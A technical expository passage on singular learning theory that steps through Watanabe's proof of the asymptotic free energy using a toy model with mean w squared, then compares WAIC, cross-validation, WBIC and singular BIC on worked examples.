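The smallest model that shows every object in the proof is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $w^2$, where the true mean is 0 and the prior is uniform on $[-1,1]$. Write $f(x,w)=\log q(x)/p(x\mid w)$ for the log likelihood ratio of one data point. Expanding the squares gives

$$f(x,w)=\tfrac12w^4-x\,w^2,\qquad K(w)=\tfrac12w^4 .$$

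So λ = ¼ and $m=1$. The Fisher information is $4w^2$, which is zero at the best parameter, $w=0$.

| Step | Tool | Without a resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the data's loss into average and noise | Law of large numbers | Holds |
| 2. Turn $K$ into a squared monomial | Hironaka's theorem | Is the resolution |
| 3. Factor the monomial out of $f$ | Power series, relatively finite variance | Fails in general: 0/0 |
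| 4. Find the limit of the noise | Central limit theorem for functions | Holds only away from the best parameters |
| 5. Find the density of states | Inverse Mellin transform | Definition holds, general form unproved |
| 6. Integrate | Substitution $t=nK$ | Fails in general |
| 7. Pass to prediction error | Two integrations by parts | Link to the free energy holds, limit λ/n unproved |

### Step 1: average and noise

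Dividing the marginal likelihood by the likelihood of the best parameter $w_0$ leaves

$$F_n=nL_n(w_0)-\log Z_n,\qquad Z_n=\int e^{-nK_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw ,$$

where $K_n(w)$ is the average of $f(X_i,w)$ over the data. Everything now depends on $Z_n$. We split the exponent into its mean and the rest:

$$nK_n(w)=nK(w)-\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(K(w)-f(X_i,w)\bigr).$$

The sum has mean zero and, at a fixed $w$, a typical size of order $\sqrt n$. In the example it equals $\sqrt n\,w^2\xi$, where $\xi=\sqrt n\bar X$ is exactly standard normal, so

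$$nK_n(w)=\tfrac n2w^4-\sqrt n\,w^2\xi .$$

When $n=10{,}000$ and $w=0.5$, the average part is 312.5 and the noise is 25ξ, so the noise hardly matters. At $w=0.1$ they are 0.5 and ξ. The noise becomes comparable to the average part near $w=n^{-1/4}$, which is also where most of the integral comes from.

We can therefore drop parameters with $K$ above some fixed ε, because their contribution to $Z_n$ shrinks exponentially in $n$, while the contribution of parameters near the best ones shrinks only like a power of $n$. A law of large numbers that holds for all $w$ at once is enough to prove this. Pepin Lehalleur points out that this kind of concentration does not require an analytic model.

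### Step 2: resolving K, where the classical proof stops

What remains is a neighbourhood of the best parameters, and here the resolution comes in. In each chart it gives

$$K(g(u))=u^{2k},\qquad \varphi(g(u))\,|g'(u)|=b(u)\,|u^h| ,$$

where $u^{2k}$ is short for $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$ and $b$ is positive. Watanabe resolves more than $K$. He applies Hironaka's theorem to the product of $K$, $\varepsilon-K$, the functions that define the edge of the parameter region and the part of the prior that can vanish. All of them then become monomials in the same coordinates, so an awkward boundary causes no extra trouble. One can also cut the charts into unit cubes.

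In the example, $u=w/2^{1/4}$ gives $K=u^4$. No blow-up is necessary, and by symmetry we can keep to $u\ge0$.

The classical proof has a different step at this point. It uses the Fisher information to rescale the parameter around $w_0$, which gives

$$nK_n\approx\tfrac n2|u|^2-\sqrt n\,\xi_n\cdot u ,$$

with a single random vector $\xi_n$ that tends to a standard normal one. Completing the square then yields both the $\frac d2\log n$ term (Laplace's method) and a posterior that tends to a normal distribution (asymptotic normality). The rescaling divides by the square root of the Fisher information, which in the example is zero.

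An obvious repair is to keep the first term of the Taylor series that does not vanish. With one parameter this works, since $w^4$ is as easy to integrate as $w^2$, but with two it can fail. Take $K=a^2b^2$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$ and substitute $a=n^{-1/4}s$ and $b=n^{-1/4}t$. Then

$$\int\!\!\int e^{-na^2b^2}\,da\,db=n^{-1/2}\int\!\!\int_{|s|,|t|\le n^{1/4}}e^{-s^2t^2}\,ds\,dt .$$

The right-hand integrand stays close to 1 along both axes, so its integral over the growing square increases like $\log n$. Laplace's method fails here because it extends the integral to the whole plane and needs the result to be a finite constant, but that integral is infinite. The cusp $(a^2-b^3)^2$ is harder to handle because its lowest-order term, $a^4$, does not involve $b$.

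Asymptotic normality fails even with one parameter. The likelihood in the example depends only on $w^2$, so however large the sample, it has two peaks, at $w=\pm\sqrt{\bar X}$, when the sample mean is positive. When the sample mean is negative, which happens half the time, the only peak is at zero.

Resolution of singularities is unnecessary for some singular models. For linear models with normal noise, Rao derives the learning coefficient and the exact marginal likelihood using elementary linear algebra. This works because the best parameters form a flat subspace and the loss is quadratic in every direction out of it.

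### Step 3: dividing the noise by the same monomial

The noise in Step 1 shrinks as $w$ approaches a best parameter, and the proof depends on exactly how fast. Its natural scale is $\sqrt{nK}$, so we would like to study the noise divided by $\sqrt{nK}$, whose variance neither grows nor vanishes, but this ratio is 0/0 at the best parameters.

A regular model with two parameters shows the problem most plainly. Let the data be pairs $(x,y)$ of independent normal variables with true means zero, and let the model have means $(a,b)$. In polar coordinates, $K=r^2/2$, and for one data point

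$$\frac{K-f}{\sqrt K}=\sqrt2\,(x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $r$, so its limit at the origin depends on the direction of approach. The ratio is therefore not a function on the whole plane, but it becomes one after blowing up the origin, because each direction can then have its own value. This is the second use of resolution in the proof. In his 2022 review, Watanabe describes both obstacles, which are measuring the volume near a singularity and defining the noise where $K$ is zero.

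For a general model we need to show that, in each chart,

$$f(x,g(u))=u^k\,a(x,u)$$

with $a$ analytic in $u$. In the example $f=u^2(u^2-\sqrt2\,x)$, so $a=u^2-\sqrt2\,x$. In general the factorisation follows from relatively finite variance, the condition that for some constant $C$, $\mathbb E[f^2]\le C\,\mathbb E[f]$ wherever $K$ is small. Suppose there is one parameter and $K=u^4$. Expand $f$ as a power series, $f=c_1(x)u+c_2(x)u^2+\dots$. If $c_1$ were not zero, $\mathbb E[f^2]$ would be of order $u^2$ near zero, and the condition caps it at $Cu^4$. So $c_1$ vanishes and $u^2$ divides $f$. With more parameters, one removes every term of the series that $u^k$ does not divide by the same reasoning.

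If the model can reproduce the truth, the condition holds automatically. The average of $e^{-f}$ over the truth is the integral of $p(x\mid w)$, which is 1, so

$$K=\mathbb E[f]=\mathbb E\bigl[f+e^{-f}-1\bigr].$$

For small $f$, the expression in brackets is about $f^2/2$. The mean of $f$ is therefore about half its mean square, and $\mathbb E[a^2]=2$ at every best parameter. According to *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, the condition also holds when the true distribution is outside the model but the model is regular for it. The condition does not hold in general when the true distribution is outside a singular model.

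A small variation on the example shows what then goes wrong. Suppose the data are pairs with true means (0, 0), and the model's means are $(w,\;1-w^2/2)$. No parameter gives the truth. The best one is $w=0$, and it is unique. Relative to that parameter,

$$f=\tfrac18w^4-x\,w+\tfrac12y\,w^2 .$$

So $K=w^4/8$ and λ is ¼ again, but $f$ now contains a term linear in $w$, which $w^2$ does not divide. The noise, about $\sqrt n\,w\,\xi$, is much larger than before. It moves the best-fitting parameter to a distance of order $n^{-1/6}$ from 0, where $nK_n$ is about $-0.94\,|\xi|^{4/3}n^{1/3}$. At $n=10{,}000$ and ξ = 1 this lowers the free energy by about 20, while $\lambda\log n$ is 2.3. The formula with $\lambda\log n$ is therefore wrong for this model, although $K$ has the same shape as in the example where the formula holds.

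The free energy has an extra term of order $\sqrt n$ when two different distributions in the model are tied for closest to the truth, because one of them will by chance fit the sample better by an amount of that order. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) derives a formula for this case.

Once $f$ factorises, the exponent in every chart takes what Watanabe calls the standard form:

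$$nK_n(g(u))=n\,u^{2k}-\sqrt n\,u^k\,\xi_n(u),\qquad \xi_n(u)=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(u^k-a(X_i,u)\bigr).$$

All the randomness is now in $\xi_n$, which is well defined everywhere, including where $K$ is zero. Watanabe remarks that the later steps use only this factorisation, so the theorem also holds for a non-analytic model if its $f$ factorises with a well-behaved $a$. It is not easy to tell whether a given model's $f$ does.

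### Step 4: a central limit theorem for a whole function

In the example, $\xi_n$ equals $\sqrt2\,\xi$ at every $u$, a single normal variable. Usually it varies with $u$. For the unit $a\tanh(bx)$ with zero truth, every point of the line $a=0$ is a best parameter, and at each one $\xi_n$ measures how closely the noise in the outputs matches the function $\tanh(bx)$. Different values of $b$ give different functions, so the values of $\xi_n$ along the line are correlated but not equal. With standard normal inputs, the correlation between $\xi_n$ at a very small positive $b$, where $\tanh(bx)$ is nearly linear, and at a very large $b$, where it is nearly a step, is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8$.

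The ordinary central limit theorem covers only finitely many values of $u$ at once. But $Z_n$ is an integral over all $u$, and an unusually large value of $\xi_n$ at some other point could dominate it. By empirical process theory, the random function $\xi_n$ converges in law to a Gaussian process $\xi(u)$, where the distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. This one has mean zero, and on the set of best parameters its covariance is $\mathbb E[a(X,u)\,a(X,v)]$, which Watanabe regards as a generalised Fisher information.

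The theorem requires a closed and bounded parameter region so that the largest gap is well defined. Watanabe also assumes that $f$ has finite moments of order six, which bounds the sixth moments of the largest values of $\xi_n$ and of its gradient. He later uses those bounds to pass from convergence in law to convergence of averages. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) works on a finite sample space, where part of the integrability condition holds automatically. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) uses the same construction for quantum models, again because the noise has no definite value on the best parameters until one resolves the singularities.

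Without a resolution, the convergence still holds on any region where $K$ stays above a fixed positive number, but Step 1 discarded that region.

### Step 5: the density of states

The exponent in the standard form depends on $u$ through $t=nu^{2k}$ and through $\xi_n(u)$. We would therefore like to integrate over $t$, which requires knowing how much prior mass lies near each value of $K$. The derivative $v'(\varepsilon)$ of the near-optimal volume measures this, and physicists call it the density of states.

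Analysts call the zeta function the Mellin transform of $v'$. An inverse transform recovers $v'$ from ζ, and each pole contributes one term. A pole $C/(z+\lambda)^m$ becomes

$$\frac{C}{(m-1)!}\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}.$$

In the example, $\zeta(z)=2^{-z}/(4z+1)$. Its only pole is at −¼, with $C=2^{1/4}/4$, so

$$v'(\varepsilon)=\frac{2^{1/4}}4\,\varepsilon^{-3/4}.$$

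We can check this directly, because the parameters with $w^4/2\le\varepsilon$ are those with $|w|\le(2\varepsilon)^{1/4}$, and differentiating that length gives the same expression.

For a cube in $r$ coordinates that all have the ratio $(h_i+1)/(2k_i)=\lambda$, Watanabe's inverse transform gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}(\log\frac1\varepsilon)^{r-1}}{2^r\,(r-1)!\,k_1\cdots k_r}.$$

For $a^2b^2$ on the unit square this is $\frac14\varepsilon^{-1/2}\log\frac1\varepsilon$, which is the derivative of the volume we found by hand.

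A chart usually also has coordinates with larger ratios. We write $x$ for the coordinates that reach the minimum ratio and $y$ for the others. As $n$ grows, the integral concentrates on the face $x=0$, leaving a power of each $y$ coordinate whose exponent is above −1, so its integral is finite. The noise then enters only through its values on that face, $\xi_n(0,y)$. Watanabe's bound on the error from this approximation is of order $1/\log n$, which is why approximations in this theory improve so slowly.

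We can define ζ and $v'$ without a resolution, but the proof that the density has this form for every analytic $K$ depends on one.

### Step 6: integrating

Substituting $t=nK$ in the density of states brings out a factor $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$ and leaves an integral in which $n$ appears only through $\xi_n$:

$$Z_n\approx\frac{(\log n)^{m-1}}{n^\lambda}\int dy\;c(y)\int_0^\infty t^{\lambda-1}\,e^{-t+\sqrt t\,\xi_n(0,y)}\,dt ,$$

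where $c(y)$ is a positive weight that does not depend on the data, and we add up the charts that have both the smallest λ and the largest $m$. Taking minus the logarithm gives $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ minus the logarithm of the double integral. The double integral depends continuously on $\xi_n$, so by Step 4 it converges in law to the same integral with the Gaussian process ξ in place of $\xi_n$. A random variable that converges in law stays bounded in probability, and this is the $O_p(1)$ in the theorem.

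In the example we can skip the approximation. With $s=n^{1/4}w$,

$$Z_n=n^{-1/4}\int_0^{n^{1/4}}e^{-s^4/2+s^2\xi}\,ds ,$$

so the free energy is

$$F_n=nL_n(0)+\tfrac14\log n-\log\int_0^{n^{1/4}}e^{-s^4/2+s^2\xi}\,ds .$$

The upper limit soon has almost no effect. At $n=10{,}000$, $\frac14\log n$ is 2.30, and the last term is −0.07 if ξ = 0, −0.73 if ξ = 1 and +0.30 if ξ = −1. The free energy falls when ξ is positive because the sample mean is then above zero. The model can partly fit a positive mean with $w^2$, but it cannot fit a negative one.

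For the regular normal mean, completing the square gave a random term of $-\xi^2/2$. Here, the integral over $s$ replaces that term and has no such simple formula, but the proof requires only that its distribution converges.

The theorem does not specify how large $n$ must be for the formula to be accurate. Pepin Lehalleur notes that Watanabe's proofs contain bounds for every $n$, but he knew of nobody who had applied them. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) proves non-asymptotic bounds for a $K$ that is already a product of powers. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also aims for finite-sample results. Its stated reasons are that Watanabe's theory is inherently asymptotic and that one often has to verify the theory's conditions after the change of coordinates.

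### Step 7: from free energy to prediction error

The increase in free energy from one more data point suggests, but does not prove, that the average generalisation error is λ/n. Even if the remainder in the free energy formula stays bounded, it could change by 0.1 each time $n$ increases by one. That is far larger than λ/n, which is 0.000025 in the example at $n=10{,}000$. Watanabe therefore works with the limiting posterior itself.

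In the example, the posterior for $s=n^{1/4}w$ is proportional to $e^{-s^4/2+s^2\xi}$. Let $M=\langle s^2\rangle$, where angle brackets denote averages over this posterior, so $M$ depends on $\xi$. To leading order, the Bayesian prediction for a new data point is a normal distribution with mean $M/\sqrt n$ and variance 1, so its divergence from the true distribution is $M^2/(2n)$. We need the average of $M^2$ over datasets, which we can find by integrating by parts twice.

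The first is over the parameter. The derivative of $s\,e^{-s^4/2+s^2\xi}$ integrates to zero over the positive half-line, so

$$\langle s^4\rangle=\tfrac12+\xi M .$$

The second is over the data. Differentiating $M$ with respect to ξ gives

$$M'(\xi)=\langle s^4\rangle-M^2=\tfrac12+\xi M-M^2 .$$

For a standard normal ξ, integration by parts gives $\mathbb E[\xi M]=\mathbb E[M']$. When we combine the two identities, $\mathbb E[\xi M]$ cancels, leaving $\mathbb E[M^2]=\frac12$. The average generalisation error is therefore $\frac1{4n}$ to leading order, and the coefficient ¼ is λ.

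Individual datasets differ a good deal from that average. The error is about $0.40/n$ when ξ = 1 and $0.04/n$ when ξ = −1.

The general proof does the same two things. Integrating over $t$ brings in λ, because $t^{\lambda-1}$ is the density of states. The result is that $nK$ and $nK_n$, each averaged over the posterior, add up to 2λ in the limit for every dataset and not only on average. In the example this sum is $\langle s^4\rangle-\xi M$, which is ½. Integrating over the data is harder, because ξ is now a random function. Watanabe replaces it with the sum

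$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_i a(x_i,u)\,g_i ,$$

where the $g_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The sum has the same limit, and he applies the one-variable identity to each $g_i$. The sixth-moment bounds from Step 4 then justify taking averages in the limit. If one raises the likelihood to a power β other than 1, the answer also involves the singular fluctuation ν, Watanabe's second invariant.

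### How the two books divide the proof

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* lists the stages by which the theorem reached its present form. A 2001 paper gave the average free energy when the true distribution is in the model. The 2009 book treated the free energy as a random variable, and a 2010 paper extended the result to true distributions outside the model, assuming relatively finite variance. In the 2009 book, Theorem 6.1 is the factorisation of Step 3, and Theorem 2.4 states that λ and $m$ do not depend on the choice of resolution. The book proves both.

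Watanabe's 2018 book moves the algebraic geometry to late in the argument. Chapter 4 covers the regular case in 35 pages. Chapter 5, the longest at 41 pages, starts from the standard form. Its section titles, as listed by the bookseller Kinokuniya, then move to the state density function, the asymptotic free energy and the renormalised posterior. A reader can therefore follow Steps 5 to 7 there without knowing about blow-ups. Chapter 6 uses a simplified statement of Hironaka's theorem to extend the results to a general $K$.

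Neither book proves Hironaka's theorem. The 2018 book covers all its background in probability in one 15-page chapter, while the 2009 book has a full chapter on empirical processes alone. A reader still needs the 2009 book for the reasons behind Steps 2 and 4, and Windisch accordingly calls the 2018 book supplementary to it in a reading list.

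## Comparing models with WAIC, cross-validation and WBIC

The formulas for the free energy and the generalisation error contain λ and the loss of an unknown best parameter, so nobody can apply them directly to data. Watanabe derived a criterion for each that needs only the data and a posterior sampler. WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data. WBIC, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, estimates the free energy. The two criteria can lead to different choices of model on the same dataset.

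### From posterior draws to WAIC

To compute WAIC, we draw parameters from the posterior and record the log likelihood of every data point at every draw. Write $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for an average over the draws, so that the Bayesian prediction is $\langle p(x\mid w)\rangle$. The training loss is the average loss of this prediction on the data that produced it:

$$T_n=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\langle p(X_i\mid w)\rangle .$$

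The generalisation loss $\mathcal G_n$ is the same average over new data from the true distribution, which we cannot compute. The functional variance $V_n$ measures how much the log likelihoods vary across the posterior:

$$V_n=\sum_{i=1}^n\operatorname{Var}_w\bigl[\log p(X_i\mid w)\bigr].$$

For the normal mean with a flat prior, the WAIC penalty term for data point $i$ is $(X_i-\bar X)^2/n+1/(2n^2)$. These terms sum to about 1, the number of parameters. A point far from the mean contributes more because it influences the fit more. *A renormalization-group inspired lattice-based framework for piecewise generalized linear models* (2026) shows that the terms in linear regression depend similarly on each point's residual and leverage.

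The criterion adds the two computable quantities:

$$\text{WAIC}=T_n+\frac{V_n}n .$$

To see why, let $L_0$ be the lowest average loss that any parameter achieves. For ordinary Bayesian inference (β = 1), Watanabe's theory gives

$$\mathbb E[\mathcal G_n]=L_0+\frac\lambda n+o\!\left(\frac1n\right),\qquad \mathbb E[T_n]=L_0+\frac{\lambda-2\nu}n+o\!\left(\frac1n\right),$$

where ν, the singular fluctuation, is half the limit of $\mathbb E[V_n]$. The training loss is too low by $2\nu/n$ on average, because the same data shaped the posterior. Adding $V_n/n$ puts back $2\nu/n$ on average, so we need to know neither λ nor ν.

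In a regular model that can represent the truth, ν and λ both equal $d/2$. If a regular model cannot represent the truth, Watanabe gives $\nu=\frac12\operatorname{tr}(IJ^{-1})$, where $I$ is the matrix of averaged products of the first derivatives of $\log p$ and $J$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. His 2010 paper on cross-validation omits the ½, which must be a slip, since the same paper gives $d/2$ when $I=J$. There is no general formula for singular models, and according to *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* the geometric meaning of ν is still unknown.

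Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, tested WAIC on a network with three tanh units and 18 parameters, using 100 datasets of 200 points each. The true function needed only one unit. Relative to the true distribution's loss on the data, the training loss averaged −0.051 and WAIC averaged 0.028. The average generalisation error was 0.026. Watanabe estimated λ ≈ 5.6 and ν ≈ 7.9, whereas a regular model would have 9 for both.

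The older deviance information criterion, or DIC, averaged −35 in the same experiment. One version of DIC evaluates the likelihood at the posterior mean of the parameters. In a singular model, the best parameters form a set that curves or crosses itself, and the average of points on such a set can lie far from it.

To compute $V_n$, one takes the variance for each data point and then sums. For the normal mean, $V_n$ is 1, while the variance of the total log likelihood is ½. Authors also scale WAIC differently. Statisticians often report the sum over data points with the sign reversed, which is $-n$ times Watanabe's WAIC.

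### Cross-validation without refitting

Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each data point from the posterior given the other $n-1$ points, and averages the losses. The mean of this average over datasets is exactly the mean generalisation loss at sample size $n-1$, for both regular and singular models. Computing it directly requires sampling from $n$ posteriors.

A shortcut uses only one. Removing $X_i$ from the data divides the posterior by $p(X_i\mid w)$, so the prediction for the missing point is $1/\langle1/p(X_i\mid w)\rangle$. The cross-validation loss is therefore

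$$\text{CV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\left\langle\frac1{p(X_i\mid w)}\right\rangle .$$

This is importance sampling, which reweights draws from one distribution to stand in for draws from another.

To compare CV with WAIC, Watanabe defines

$$C(\alpha)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\langle p(X_i\mid w)^\alpha\rangle .$$

Then $\text{CV}=C(-1)$ and $\text{WAIC}=-C(1)+C''(0)$. When we expand both as power series in α around zero, the first three terms agree, and to leading order

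$$\text{CV}-\text{WAIC}\approx\tfrac1{12}\,C''''(0).$$

Singular learning theory shows that the $k$-th derivative, for $k$ from 2 to 4, is of order $n^{-k/2}$, even when the posterior is far from normal. The difference between WAIC and CV is therefore of order $1/n^2$, while the quantity we want to estimate, $\lambda/n$, is of order $1/n$. This holds for each dataset, not only on average. In the tanh experiment, the correlation between WAIC and CV over the 100 datasets was 0.996.

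The same paper also proves that the cross-validation excess and the generalisation excess add up to $2\lambda/n$ for every dataset, apart from terms smaller than $1/n$. The first is the cross-validation loss minus the best parameter's loss on the data, and the second is the generalisation loss minus $L_0$. So for a given model, the datasets with the lowest cross-validation excess are those on which the model predicts new data worst. In the experiment, the correlation between WAIC and the true generalisation error was −0.87. WAIC is right on average, but a difference of order $1/n$ between two models on one dataset is weak evidence about which predicts better.

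### Where each method fails

The importance weights $1/p(X_i\mid w)$ can be very uneven. If $X_i$ is very unlikely under a few draws, those draws dominate the average, and the variance of the weights can be infinite. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) smooths the weights with a method called Pareto-smoothed importance sampling. For each data point, the method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, to the largest 20% of the weights and replaces those weights with the values expected under the fitted distribution.

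The fitted shape parameter $\hat k$ also indicates when the estimate may be unreliable. Below 0.5 the weights have finite variance and the estimate converges quickly. Vehtari and colleagues saw good results up to about 0.7. Above that, they recommend sampling the posterior without the problem point, using cross-validation with about ten larger held-out groups, or choosing a more robust model. For WAIC they have only a rule of thumb from simulations, which is to distrust it if any term of $V_n$ exceeds 0.4.

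They argue for smoothed cross-validation because WAIC can be badly wrong when the prior is weak or some observations are influential. As an extreme example, suppose every observation has its own unknown mean, with a normal prior of standard deviation 100 and noise of variance 1. Without observation $i$, only the prior informs its mean, so the true leave-one-out loss for a value near zero is about 5.5. With it, the posterior for that mean is roughly normal around $X_i$ with variance 1. The training loss is then about 1.3 and the variance term is ½, so WAIC is about 1.8. Weakening the prior further raises the true loss without limit but leaves WAIC at about 1.8. The importance weights fail here too, since their tail has $k$ very close to 1. Both methods give a warning, however, because the variance term is above its threshold of 0.4 and $k$ is above its threshold of 0.7.

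Watanabe's arguments for WAIC predate that comparison. In 2010 he already warned that the importance weights can have infinite variance when the parameter space is unbounded, and his theorems assume a bounded one. In *Bayesian Cross Validation and WAIC for Predictive Prior Design* (2015), he shows that for regular models, minimising the cross-validation loss and minimising WAIC asymptotically give the same prior, the one that minimises the average generalisation loss. Maximising the marginal likelihood does not in general give that prior.

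These results are compatible with the view of Vehtari and colleagues, who accept that the two criteria agree asymptotically. Watanabe's theorem keeps the model and prior fixed while $n$ grows. In the extreme case, every new observation adds a parameter, so the theorem does not apply. For a fixed model with plenty of data, the choice between the two criteria hardly matters. With weak priors or influential points, smoothed cross-validation is safer, mainly because its diagnostic $\hat k$ has a theoretical basis that the 0.4 rule for WAIC lacks.

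Both methods need accurate posterior draws. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) points out that they also need data that divide into nearly independent pieces, which makes them hard to apply to time series and spatial data.

### Estimating the marginal likelihood

The free energy is the total loss from predicting the data one point at a time, where the first prediction uses only the prior and each later one also uses the points before it. WAIC instead estimates the loss on the next point once all $n$ points have been observed.

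Free energy and predictive loss differ most in how they penalize unnecessary parameters. Suppose a larger model fits no better than a smaller one, but its λ is higher by Δ. Its free energy is higher by about $\Delta\log n$, which grows without limit, so minimizing free energy eventually rules out the larger model. Its total predictive loss, $n\mathcal G_n$, is higher by only about Δ on average, however large $n$ becomes. Random variation of the same size can hide that difference, so minimizing WAIC or the cross-validation loss continues to select the larger model some of the time.

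WBIC estimates the free energy from a tempered posterior, one with the likelihood raised to a power β:

$$\text{WBIC}=\langle nL_n(w)\rangle_\beta,\qquad\beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* explains why one temperature is enough. Let $F_n(\beta)$ be the free energy computed with the tempered likelihood. It is zero at β = 0, and its derivative is the tempered average of $nL_n$. The free energy $F_n(1)$ is therefore the average of that derivative over β between 0 and 1. Because the derivative falls steadily as β rises, exactly one value β* gives a tempered average equal to the free energy. To leading order, the tempered average exceeds $nL_n(w_0)$ by $\lambda/\beta$, while the free energy exceeds it by $\lambda\log n$. Setting these equal gives $\beta=1/\log n$, and λ cancels. Watanabe proves that $\beta^*\log n$ tends to 1 in probability, and that

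$$\text{WBIC}=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n+U_n\sqrt{\tfrac12\lambda\log n}+O_p(1),$$

where $U_n$ is random with mean zero.

The first two terms match the free energy, but the agreement is looser than the BIC's in a regular model:

- The random term grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. It vanishes for regular models and for reduced-rank regression. It does not vanish for the normal model with mean $w^2$.
- The free energy contains $-(m-1)\log\log n$, which WBIC misses on average. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) sets out the two expansions.
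- WBIC does not capture the constant that depends on the prior. For the normal mean with a prior of standard deviation 100 and $n=100$, the exact penalty is 6.9 and WBIC gives 2.3.

The third point helps to explain the results of *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015), which tested WBIC on a range of regular and singular models. WBIC generally did adequately with informative priors, but could systematically overestimate the marginal likelihood, especially in small samples.

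Running the sampler at two temperatures gives an estimate of λ itself. The unknown $nL_n(w_0)$ appears in both tempered averages, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\langle nL_n\rangle_{\beta_1}-\langle nL_n\rangle_{\beta_2}}{1/\beta_1-1/\beta_2}.$$

Watanabe tested WBIC and the estimates of λ on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3, using 100 datasets of 500 points. WBIC chose three hidden units every time. Adding a fourth unit raised WBIC by 6.8 on average, while BIC would add a penalty of 37 for the 12 extra parameters. The estimates of λ averaged 13.44 for three units and 16.53 for six, compared with exact values of 13.5 and 17.

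### Singular BIC

Even where mathematicians have worked out λ and $m$, their values depend on the true distribution, so we can't simply put them into the free energy formula. To decide whether data come from one component or two, for example, we would need a coefficient that depends on the answer. Drton and Plummer call this a paradox of circular reasoning.

Their singular BIC first approximates a model's marginal likelihood under each possible truth, which can be the model itself or any smaller model it contains. It then averages these values to get the model's final approximation, weighting each possible truth by that truth's own final approximation. Because the model is one of its own possible truths, its final approximation appears on both sides of the equation, but one can solve the equations one model at a time, starting from the smallest.

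The singular BIC requires only the maximum likelihood fit and a table of coefficients, with no tempered sampling. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, object that needing this table limits the problems the criterion can handle. They also ask why one should invoke Bayesian principles for what is at best an approximation.

The name "WBIC" can refer to two different quantities. Watanabe's WBIC is the tempered average, which can be computed without knowing λ. In their conference slides, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues instead use the name for the expansion $nL_n+\lambda\log n$.

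### One component or two

The following calculation compares all these criteria on one problem. Suppose 10,000 measurements come from a standard normal distribution, and we compare two models. The first is the standard normal, which has no free parameters. The second is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means μ and −μ, with a uniform prior for μ on $[-1,1]$. The mixture equals the true distribution only at μ = 0.

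Expanding the log likelihood for small μ gives $K\approx\mu^4/4$, so λ = ¼ and $m=1$. The data matter mainly through their mean square, which should be 1. Let ξ be $\sqrt{n/2}$ times its excess over 1, which is approximately standard normal. With $s^2=\sqrt{n/2}\,\mu^2$,

$$nK_n\approx\tfrac12s^4-s^2\xi .$$

This is the same exponent as for the normal model with mean $w^2$, so every criterion reduces to an integral over $s$. The table gives each criterion for the mixture minus its value for the single normal, on the scale of total loss, for three possible datasets. Positive values favour the single normal. The values omit terms that vanish as $n$ grows, which are about 0.1 or less here.

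| Criterion | ξ = −1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Singular BIC | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| WBIC | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Exact free energy | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| $n\,\times$ WAIC | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| $n\,\times$ true generalisation error | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

All the criteria choose one component for these datasets. The BIC overstates the evidence for one component by at least 2.2, a factor of about nine or more in the marginal likelihood. WBIC and the singular BIC are within about 0.5 of the exact value. WBIC varies more between datasets than the free energy does, because of the random term $U_n$.

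The singular BIC at ξ = 0 is easy to check. Take the single normal's marginal likelihood as 1. The mixture's is about $n^{-1/4}=0.1$ if one component is true and $n^{-1/2}=0.01$ if two are. The mixture's value $x$ must then satisfy

$$x=\frac{0.1\times1+0.01\,x}{1+x},$$

so $x=0.092$, and minus its logarithm is 2.4.

In each column, the last two rows add up to ½, which is 2λ. WAIC is negative, and so favours the mixture, when ξ is above 1.17. This happens for about 12% of datasets, however much data is collected. On these same datasets, the mixture's generalisation error is more than twice its average. Wrongly selecting the mixture matters little for prediction, since the extra loss per data point is of order 0.0001. The free energy is the better criterion for finding how many components exist.

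The singular fluctuation ν of this mixture is about 0.17, below its λ of 0.25. In the tanh network, ν was greater than λ, so neither invariant is always the larger.

### What carries over to neural networks

The sampling estimator of the local learning coefficient takes WBIC's tempered average near the trained parameter, subtracts the network's own loss and divides by $\log n$. It therefore contains WBIC's random term divided by $\log n$, which is $U_n/\sqrt{2\lambda\log n}$ as a fraction of λ. Watanabe proves that the mean square of $U_n$ is below 1 when the model can represent the truth. With λ = 100 and a million data points, the typical error from this term is at most 2%. For the mixture above, the bound is 47%.

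WAIC seldom appears in work on large networks, partly because it estimates the loss of a prediction averaged over the posterior, while engineers normally use a single trained network. It also requires accurate draws from the whole posterior at β = 1. For his 18-parameter network, Watanabe ran ten chains for each dataset and discarded the first 100,000 steps of each. Nobody can sample a network with millions of parameters so thoroughly. Computing $V_n$ from 1,000 draws on a million examples would take a billion evaluations of the network. With that much data, setting some examples aside and measuring the loss on them directly takes far less computation.

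## Entering through statistical physics

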